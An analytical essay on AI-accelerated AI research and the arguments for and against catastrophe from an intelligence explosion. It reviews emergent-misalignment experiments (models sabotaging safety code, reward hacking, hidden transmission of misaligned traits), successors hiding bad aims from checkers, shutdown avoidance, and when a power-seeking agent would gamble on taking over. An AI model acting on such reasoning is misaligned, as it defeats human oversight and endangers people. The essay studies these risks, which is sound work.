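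A formula shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Let m be the current pace of progress relative to the old one, counting only the part that AI caused. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from software, and w the weight of labour in research. Before any allowance for harder ideas, the necessary gain in labour is

$$\left(1+\frac{m-1}{s}\right)^{1/w}.$$

With m = 2 and s between one-half and two-thirds, the bracket is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate for software. The table below keeps that range for s and varies the other two quantities. The middle row uses METR's 1.9, with 80% of the increase attributed to AI. The bottom row uses the same 80% share with 1.4, the estimate that includes all developers' models.

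| Pace due to AI (m) | Software speedup | Labour gain if labour has half the weight | Labour gain if labour has a third of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5–3.0 | 6–9 | 16–27 |
| 1.72 | 2.1–2.4 | 4–6 | 9–15 |
| 1.32 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.2–2.7 | 3–4 |

So the same reasoning supports a gain anywhere from about twofold to more than twentyfold. Ho and Whitfill's figures suggested a weight on labour of roughly one third, which pushes the estimate up, because the less labour matters, the more of it is needed to explain a given speedup. The estimate would fall if AI tools also helped researchers get more from each hour of computing, because some of the extra progress would then come from better experiments, and a smaller increase in labour would be enough to explain the rest.

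Cotra notes that a tenfold gain fits well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated a roughly twelvefold gain from the best internal model. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's overall gain.

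There are good reasons to discount such answers. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that people believed AI tools let them work three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. That month, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey it had relied on gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

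Records of code avoid the problem of self-assessment, but the amount of code can overstate productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. His assumption is a strong one, because Claude writes much of the code and a model can easily write more lines than a job needs.

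The tenfold figure would have seemed very high a few months earlier. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain from an early Mythos model in April, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup of all their activities very unlikely and said that believing in one would mean radically shorter forecasts. A gain of at least a few times now looks likely if METR is right about the doubling and its cause. Tenfold is possible, but the polls shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

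### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

An intelligence explosion requires research to keep accelerating. If r is too low for that, useful AI assistants might double the pace of research once without accelerating it further.

Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet self-sustaining. METR's later finding doesn't contradict theirs, because it measured the pace at one company, not whether that pace would keep rising without more chips and staff. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration, and it found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted this part of the analysis,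 which is the most important part for judging whether an explosion is likely.

Cotra's third step gives some reason to expect more acceleration, because a year at the doubled rate would be a sign that the boost from AI is growing quickly. She calls superintelligence within a year the "naive extrapolation" if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation holds only if each gain in benchmark scores brings a comparable gain in research ability, but METR measured scores on tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

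The sceptics' strongest argument rests on this gap between gradable tasks and real research. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had been flat. METR concedes that it may overstate the acceleration for a related reason. It cautions that the speedup may not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to define, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Choosing a research question and recognising a worthless result are messy tasks, and people would have to hand both over to AI before AI led the research.

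METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's effects in the world. Recent forecasts have also been too low. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Current projections put full automation within the next year or two. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, which thezvi quotes, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In a September 2026 paper, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and 18 others noted that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. But a rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't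 show how long the rest will take, because people hand over the easiest work first.

### Who sets the aims, and who can stop the work?

OpenAI says people still choose its research priorities, and The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control at Anthropic. By the definition used here, AI development in late 2026 is human-led. Leadership involves doing the research, choosing its aims and being able to stop it. People have given up part of the first and kept the other two.

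Anthropic has made some use of its ability to pause AI development. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help make future models more capable. Amodei wants the US Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days, and he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The proposal resembles Chalmers's cautious intelligence explosion, in which people study each generation before it builds the next.

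A mandatory wait between generations would directly limit the speed of the loop. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year, even if training took no time, and a 14-day wait would allow at most 26. Neither rule limits how much better each generation is than the last, and Anthropic exempts safety research from its own rule, so new models would still do some research during the wait.

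Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic keeps to any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities work. The criticism shows that the power to stop currently belongs to the company, which loses ground to competitors whenever it stops. It doesn't show that the delay is a sham, and its author accepts that something probably moved, since Anthropic had already told investors about a delay and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

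Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company.

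## Would minds of non-human origin share human aims?

The pessimistic argument assumes that the minds an intelligence explosion produces will not share human aims, usually on the grounds that they will not have human origins. People have very similar brains, shaped by the same evolution, and almost all of them grow up among other people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates this with the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, but they are very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist. Someone who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose.

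An intelligent alien's aims would be further from human ones, but it would probably still care about things like food, injury and offspring because it would have evolved. A designed mind need not care about any of these. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom warns that even an emulated human might not keep the values of the person it was copied from, because faulty copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

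*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation of intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, a superintelligence that cares only about something trivial is highly unrealistic. But the argument from evolution shows only that evolved minds have values. A trained system learns from whatever its developers reward, so the same reasoning suggests that its values, good or bad, will come from its training.

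### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He says "more or less" to allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

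The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether or not that goal respects humans. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the thesis in a similarly modest way. High capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare, so it isn't enough reason to trust a system.

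The pessimistic case requires misaligned minds to be likely, not just possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI slide from "possible" to "likely", and sometimes to the bolder claim that intelligence and motives are almost entirely independent. If they were, disaster would be close to certain, because goals compatible with human existence make up a tiny part of all possible goals and a random draw would almost surely miss them. The essay includes two small polls on what the orthogonality thesis says. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small to show how common each reading is, but they suggest that the name confuses people.

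AI systems don't get their goals at random. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and nearly all of them want to avoid destroying the world. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, but he departed from this when he wrote that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build than human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012. Developers have since found it easy to make language models that talk sensibly about kindness and fairness, and it isn't obvious how they would make one whose only goal was to count sand.

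AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* states the claim that the pessimist needs, which is that machine learning will generally produce systems with goals other than the ones their makers trained them towards. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this claim but gives no evidence for it, and that evidence has to come from how training works.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

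Some philosophers think the argument fails even before training is considered. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond human control. But they argue that the two can't be combined, because each is true only of a different kind of intelligence.

The claim about control concerns general intelligence, the broad kind humans have but at a higher level, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. A superintelligence with general intelligence can do what people do, including thinking about its goals and revising them on ethical grounds. One with only instrumental intelligence resembles a chess program, which plays superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board.

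Pessimists often describe a chess computer that realises it could win more games by acquiring more electricity or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon point out that such a machine is already thinking about more than chess. They call it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

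The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can think both thoughts, but can only judge whether one goal is better than another by the standard of its current goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would nearly always keep the old one. Häggström allows exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and offered a huge number of paperclips if it did, the first machine would agree to change.

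For the same reason, a more intelligent Go program would not necessarily conclude that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", that conclusion is false, and a more intelligent mind accepts fewer false conclusions.

Häggström's reply works for a machine with one clear goal, but less well for a mind with competing aims, which can use some of them to criticise others, as people do. Trained systems may well have competing aims. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a general intelligence could change its aims by thinking about them. But they give no strong reason to expect the new aims to suit humans, since a mind that starts with different aims from ours could think just as carefully and reach different conclusions.

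### Would better reasoning lead to better values?

All minds might come to share the same aims if there were a moral truth to find. Many people believe that thinking hard has improved their own moral views, so a far better thinker's views might improve much more. According to Häggström, this convergence would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it.

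It is especially doubtful that knowing what is right leads to acting on it. David Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire, while Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings both clearer moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis survives even if Hume was wrong. Even if moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, he says, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed for full understanding. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

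The moral truth would also have to favour human survival. If only pleasure and suffering mattered, a superintelligence that acted on that truth would have reason to turn human bodies into something that yields more pleasure per kilogram. According to Müller and Cannon, the idea that human extinction would be ethically best "has some arguments speaking in its favour". They don't endorse the idea, and they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

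So moral convergence could prevent a bad outcome, but only if several doubtful claims are all true. Häggström concludes that the risk stays above zero because nobody can be certain that they are. That is correct, but much weaker than the pessimist's conclusion.

### Does human text make a human mind?

Bostrom was writing about machines that someone designs from scratch. Developers instead make today's leading systems by training a network to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then training it further with feedback and rewards. These systems did not descend from humans, but almost all their information about the world came from people.

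Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, thinks training on human data makes AI systems much less alien than pessimists suppose. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he considers whether the language model GPT-4 merely understands human morality without caring about it. He calls this logically possible but less plausible than the simple explanation that its good behaviour generalises much as a person's would. He also expects that even AI systems with unintended aims would share human social and moral concepts, because they would have learned from human data.

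Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* goes further, describing today's AI systems as nicer than people and attributing this to their training data. But it also acknowledges "truly massive uncertainty" about the values of future systems, and points out that even if AI systems have good values on average, the ones that seize power would probably be among those with worse values.

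Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think training selects for behaviour and leaves the underlying aims largely undetermined. Many different inner drives could produce the same helpful answers during training but very different actions once the system has new abilities and options. Soares gave their favourite example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well but led people to eat badly once they could manufacture biscuits and fast food.

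Human training data doesn't change their minds. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She becomes very good at it without getting drunk, and being drunk would actually make her predictions worse. In the same way, they argue, a network that predicts kind people need not become kind. *If AIs are trained on human data*, another supplement, concedes that human data makes an AI system somewhat likelier to care about human concepts. But they think this helps very little, because a superintelligence would have to care about those concepts in exactly the right way. (Whether even slight or distorted care might be enough to spare humans depends partly on what sparing them would cost.)

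The actress analogy illustrates the difference between knowing human values and being moved by them well, but it is less helpful for working out what the system does want. The actress had a personality before she walked into the bar, whereas the network starts with none, so any drives it ends up with must also come from training. Developers also train the network to do more than predict, so that it behaves as one consistent character. That might give it the character's aims, or it might only make it better at playing the character.

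Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but one of their objections is strong. Evolution can only adjust genes, which contain nothing that an organism learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network. They think this makes training more like a human upbringing. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too, and in their words, "You do get what you train for." *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* instead compares training to the work of a breeder who picks the animals that show the behaviour she wants. A breeder has much more control than natural selection does, but only over what she can observe.

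Their other objections are weaker. They compare suspicion of friendly AI systems to suspecting that a colleague who brings in biscuits is trying to poison the office. But people trust the colleague partly because she has a human brain and upbringing, and the dispute is about whether to extend that kind of trust to AI systems. They also argue that the documented bad behaviour of AI systems, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is human and not alien. This counts against the claim that the systems have alien drives, but it's not very reassuring, because a superintelligence with the aims of a human tyrant would also be bad for humanity.

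Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for making no predictions testable on existing systems. This criticism is largely fair, but experimenters can still test how reliably training for one thing produces only that thing.

### Experiments on trained models

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

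The control experiment is more informative than the headline figure because it shows that the insecure code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. When the researchers kept the code but had users request it for a computer security class, the misalignment did not appear. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would secretly sabotage a user's program. This supports Barnett in one respect, since the bad behaviour spread in a pattern familiar from human stories. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because training on examples that contained only bad code produced a model that sometimes praised tyranny.

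MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and reward on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for a safety project meant to help detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

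Ordinary safety training then fixed the model's behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The researchers had much more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

Researchers designed both experiments to produce bad behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary models go wrong. The results also don't establish that a model has lasting aims, since it could tend to give nasty answers without having a goal that it plans around. They do show that small details of the training, including the apparent reason for an action, can change a model's behaviour in situations far removed from the training task. Developers therefore probably can't rely on getting only what they train for. But a change of wording removed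 most of the problem, so it also seems unlikely that good values are impossible to achieve.

### From one generation to the next

In an AI-led explosion, AI systems rather than human developers would train most new systems. Each generation would write much of the training material for the next, grade its answers and choose what to reward. An error in one generation's aims could therefore affect the aims of every later one.

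A toy model shows what matters most. Aims don't really come in a single number, but suppose that $e_n$ measures how far generation n's aims are from human aims, that each generation adds a new error d, and that the process removes a fraction c of the error it inherits:

$$e_{n+1}=(1-c)\,e_n+d.$$

Suppose the first system has no error and each of the next forty-nine generations adds an error of d. At 10% a generation, that is enough for a hundredfold rise in intelligence. If each generation also removes a fifth of the error it inherits, the total never exceeds 5d. If it removes none, the total reaches 49d. If it amplifies the inherited error by a tenth, perhaps because a skewed system rewards answers even more skewed than its own, the total passes 1,000d. The total depends on the size of each new error, but over many generations it depends much more on whether anything corrects the old ones.

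Barnett expects correction to win. Judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so humans should be able to judge a system slightly smarter than themselves and shape its rewards accordingly. That system can then help them align a smarter one, and so on. A commenter on his post objected that, by this reasoning, GPT-2 should be able to oversee the much stronger GPT-4 through a chain of models. The commenter said that in published tests such chains helped with chess puzzles but not with judging the quality of a chatbot's answers. The commenter thought a chain might work if every model in it reasoned carefully about what better-informed humans would want, but doubted that GPT-4 was good enough to do so. The tests don't refute Barnett, because GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for a competent human overseer, but they do show that he can't assume c is positive.

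Errors can also pass between models in ways that inspecting the training data would not reveal. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it produce only sequences of numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers and asked it for its favourite animal. It chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, a misaligned model wrote the numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on them still gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time. The effect generally failed when the two models had different starting networks, so a laboratory that trained each generation from a fresh start would probably avoid this route. The older system could still pass on errors openly, through its grades and its choice of examples.

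Systems with definite goals might pass them on deliberately, not only by accident. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, because those goals are more likely to be achieved if something still pursues them in the future. By the same logic, an AI system would want its successors to share its goals. A system with good aims would check the next generation for drift more thoroughly than any human could, but one with bad aims would have reason to preserve them and hide them from the people checking.

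Häggström, who credits the idea to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a mind's goals as moving through the space of possible goals until they settle. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle almost anywhere, while complete moral convergence would mean that they could settle in only one place. If the truth lies in between, there may be several resting points, some much better for humans than others, and developers would need to start the first system close enough to a good one. The earliest generations, which humans still train and test, would then matter more than all the later ones.

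Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this early work would carry over. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on systems that could. Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect people to find and fix problems throughout this period.

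The length of this middle period depends on the speed of the explosion. If three years of AI progress happened in one, as Davidson and Houlden thought more likely than not, people would have a third of the usual time to find each problem. Some problems would also be hard to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in conversation after safety training, so testing it only by talking to it would have missed its problems.

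## Why would such minds seek resources, and how much would they want?

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that most goals give AI systems reason to keep gathering resources past the point humans could live with. Energy, matter and computing power plausibly help with nearly any goal. The recent dispute is mostly about whether AI systems would want more of them than humans could tolerate.

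### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot will resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers take special care. Nobody has to program these behaviours in, because a machine that is trying to win at chess can't win while it is off and may win more with extra computers. Omohundro also expected such machines to improve themselves and to protect their goals from change. He called all of these "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

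In 2012 Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he applied the thesis to a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. He argued that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, which include human bodies, and to eliminate potential threats, which might include humans.

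The "so" in Bostrom's thesis carries much of the argument, because it moves from what would be useful to what agents will do.

### A model in which indifference is enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent can act in every region at each step. Some actions use up resources and some produce them. The agent gives each region's final state a score, and it picks the plan with the highest total:

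$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The agent is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever happens there. Suppose humans live in region h and the agent is indifferent to it.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region, h, that returns the resources it uses and yields extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If h offers a cheap lunch and the agent has the spare resources to start it, at least one of the agent's best plans involves gathering resources in h. If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans involve gathering resources in h. This still holds if the agent cares a little about h, as long as its gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, the most it could gain or lose over the state of h.

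These theorems are weaker than they sound, because a plan satisfies them if it includes one resource-producing action in h, such as installing a single solar panel in a desert. The conclusion that the agent strips the region comes from a toy example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which ruins it but yields one unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

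Suppose that h has four bits and that the only other region has four 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of the 0s to flip the other two, and it finishes with two 1s. If it burns all of h, it can flip all four 0s and finishes with four 1s. Destroying h isn't one of the agent's goals, but leaving h alone would halve the score it can achieve.

The stripping depends on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumption that there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in h, so the agent always has more work to do. If only one of the four bits elsewhere starts as a 0, the agent burns one bit of h to flip it and has no use for the other three bits of h. Even in this model, how much the agent takes depends on how much it can use for its goal.

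The model makes several other assumptions:

- The agent maximises its score perfectly, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit would take something close to omniscience.
- Extra resources never do it any harm.
- Only the final state counts, so it loses nothing by spending time on gathering.
- It stands outside the world it acts on, and other agents appear only as predictable parts of the regions.

Within these assumptions, richer resources elsewhere don't protect humans, since the agent can gather those as well as the resources in the humans' region. Humans are safe only if stripping their region would use more resources than it yields, or if the agent's goal gives enough weight to what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn about systems that maximise a goal that leaves out much of what humans value, but they don't conclude that powerful AI systems are bound to be dangerous.

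### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and four colleagues studied what most goals would favour, without dividing the world into regions. Their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), reached its conference version in 2021. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the greatest total reward, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ for each step of delay. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards R it might have:

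$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here V* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts the reward for s itself because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite when γ is close to 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions, and that actions which keep more options open tend to be optimal. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any assignment of rewards to states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

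Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or go to any of nine other states and stay there. If ten different rewards are shuffled among these ten states, shutting down has the highest reward in one-tenth of the possible arrangements. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on, even though no reward is given for survival itself.

The theorems cover options and shutdown but not resources. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when future rewards count almost as much as present ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds little argument for this conjecture. An agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and one such goal might be saving the whales.

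The "nine out of ten" figure also isn't the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown, because the model contains no training process. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. Most ways of shuffling his values among those four outcomes favour a crime, but his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling, so this is almost no evidence of how likely he was to become a criminal.

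His second objection keeps the counting method but replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 99 states and the outside world has nine, the highest reward is in Dreamland in about 92% of shuffles. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland over the outside world. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see the 99 states as much the same can no longer use the number of states to predict behaviour.

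Both objections succeed if the theorems are read as forecasts. Developers can still learn from the theorems that most possible goals would not lead a system to accept shutdown, so it has to be trained to do so. Clark describes a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that comes closer to real training. They considered all the goals that would fit a system's behaviour in training, and argued that a system that learned one of them would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Like the theorems, their result is mathematical rather than experimental, and it assumes that training gives the system a goal.

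### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two halves of Bostrom's thesis. It may be true that a superintelligence would benefit from having resources, but it doesn't follow that it would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his aims. He isn't at all likely to try to get it, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. His example for machines is one whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to gather resources, the milk would arrive later. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent never faces this problem, because only the final state matters to it.)

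One reply is that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That answer works well for drawbacks such as lost time, but less well for the chance of failure, which tends to fall as ability rises, whatever the agent wants.

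Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are random and works out what it would do. In a one-off choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards gathering resources, improving itself or surviving. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the case for keeping desires, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

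The bias towards later choices can be seen in a game that offers a different prize each day for ten days and ends when the agent takes one. An agent with random tastes likes the first prize best only one time in ten, so it waits nine times out of ten. But wanting more choices is different from wanting to live. An agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette, which lets it choose again if it survives. All else equal, the bias makes the agent more likely to play roulette.

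These results depend on how Gallow randomly assigns desires. He gives every way the world could go its own independent value, so the agent may care intensely about whether it interrupted its calculation of pi, as well as about how many digits it finds. These random likes and dislikes can easily outweigh the usefulness of resources. A system with one simple goal would be indifferent to most such details, so the usefulness of resources would count for more. Gallow's argument is therefore strong against anyone who predicts resource-seeking from knowing nothing about an agent's goals, but weaker against someone who has a particular goal in mind.

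Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands that range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost surely choose it, and will accept a small loss or risk to get it. More money, energy or computing power might expand the range in this way, although Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

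Most real options, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise any single outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which raises its chance of success from 92% to 100%. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

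Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents of the kind he models would find that chance tempting, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to sacrifice a great deal to pursue it. He notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends would all defer to any suggestion about pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly competitive.

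### Some power, or all of it

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that a pessimist about catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the people who live in them.

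Misalignment alone doesn't remove such restraints. As Thorstad points out, a system that values humans drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that, by its own values, what it could realistically gain would outweigh the harm of disempowering humans.

A worked example shows what this depends on. An agent can safely keep 1% of all resources, or it can gamble on taking everything. If the gamble fails, it ends up with nothing. Let u(x) be the value it gets from a share x, with u(0) = 0, and let p be its chance of success. It gambles when

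$$p\,u(1)>u(0.01).$$

If value is proportional to resources, so that u(x) = x, the AI gambles whenever its chance of success, p, is above 1%, so it would accept a 98% chance of ruin.

Now let the goal be satiable, meaning that extra resources soon add almost nothing:

$$u(x)=\frac{x}{x+0.001}.$$

The agent gets a value of 0.909 from 1% of resources and 0.999 from all of them, so it gambles only if p is above 91%. The constant 0.001 determines how quickly the goal is satisfied, since a 0.1% share gets the agent halfway to the maximum value of 1. A different constant would change the threshold.

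| Share of all resources that brings the agent halfway to the maximum | Chance of success above which it gambles |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 2% |
| None (value proportional to resources) | 1% |

So the same agent, with the same opportunity, might attack on very poor odds or hold back on good ones. "Most goals make resources useful" is true in every row, since u keeps rising with x. To argue from the usefulness of resources to a takeover, a pessimist also has to make some claim about the shape of the goal and the odds.

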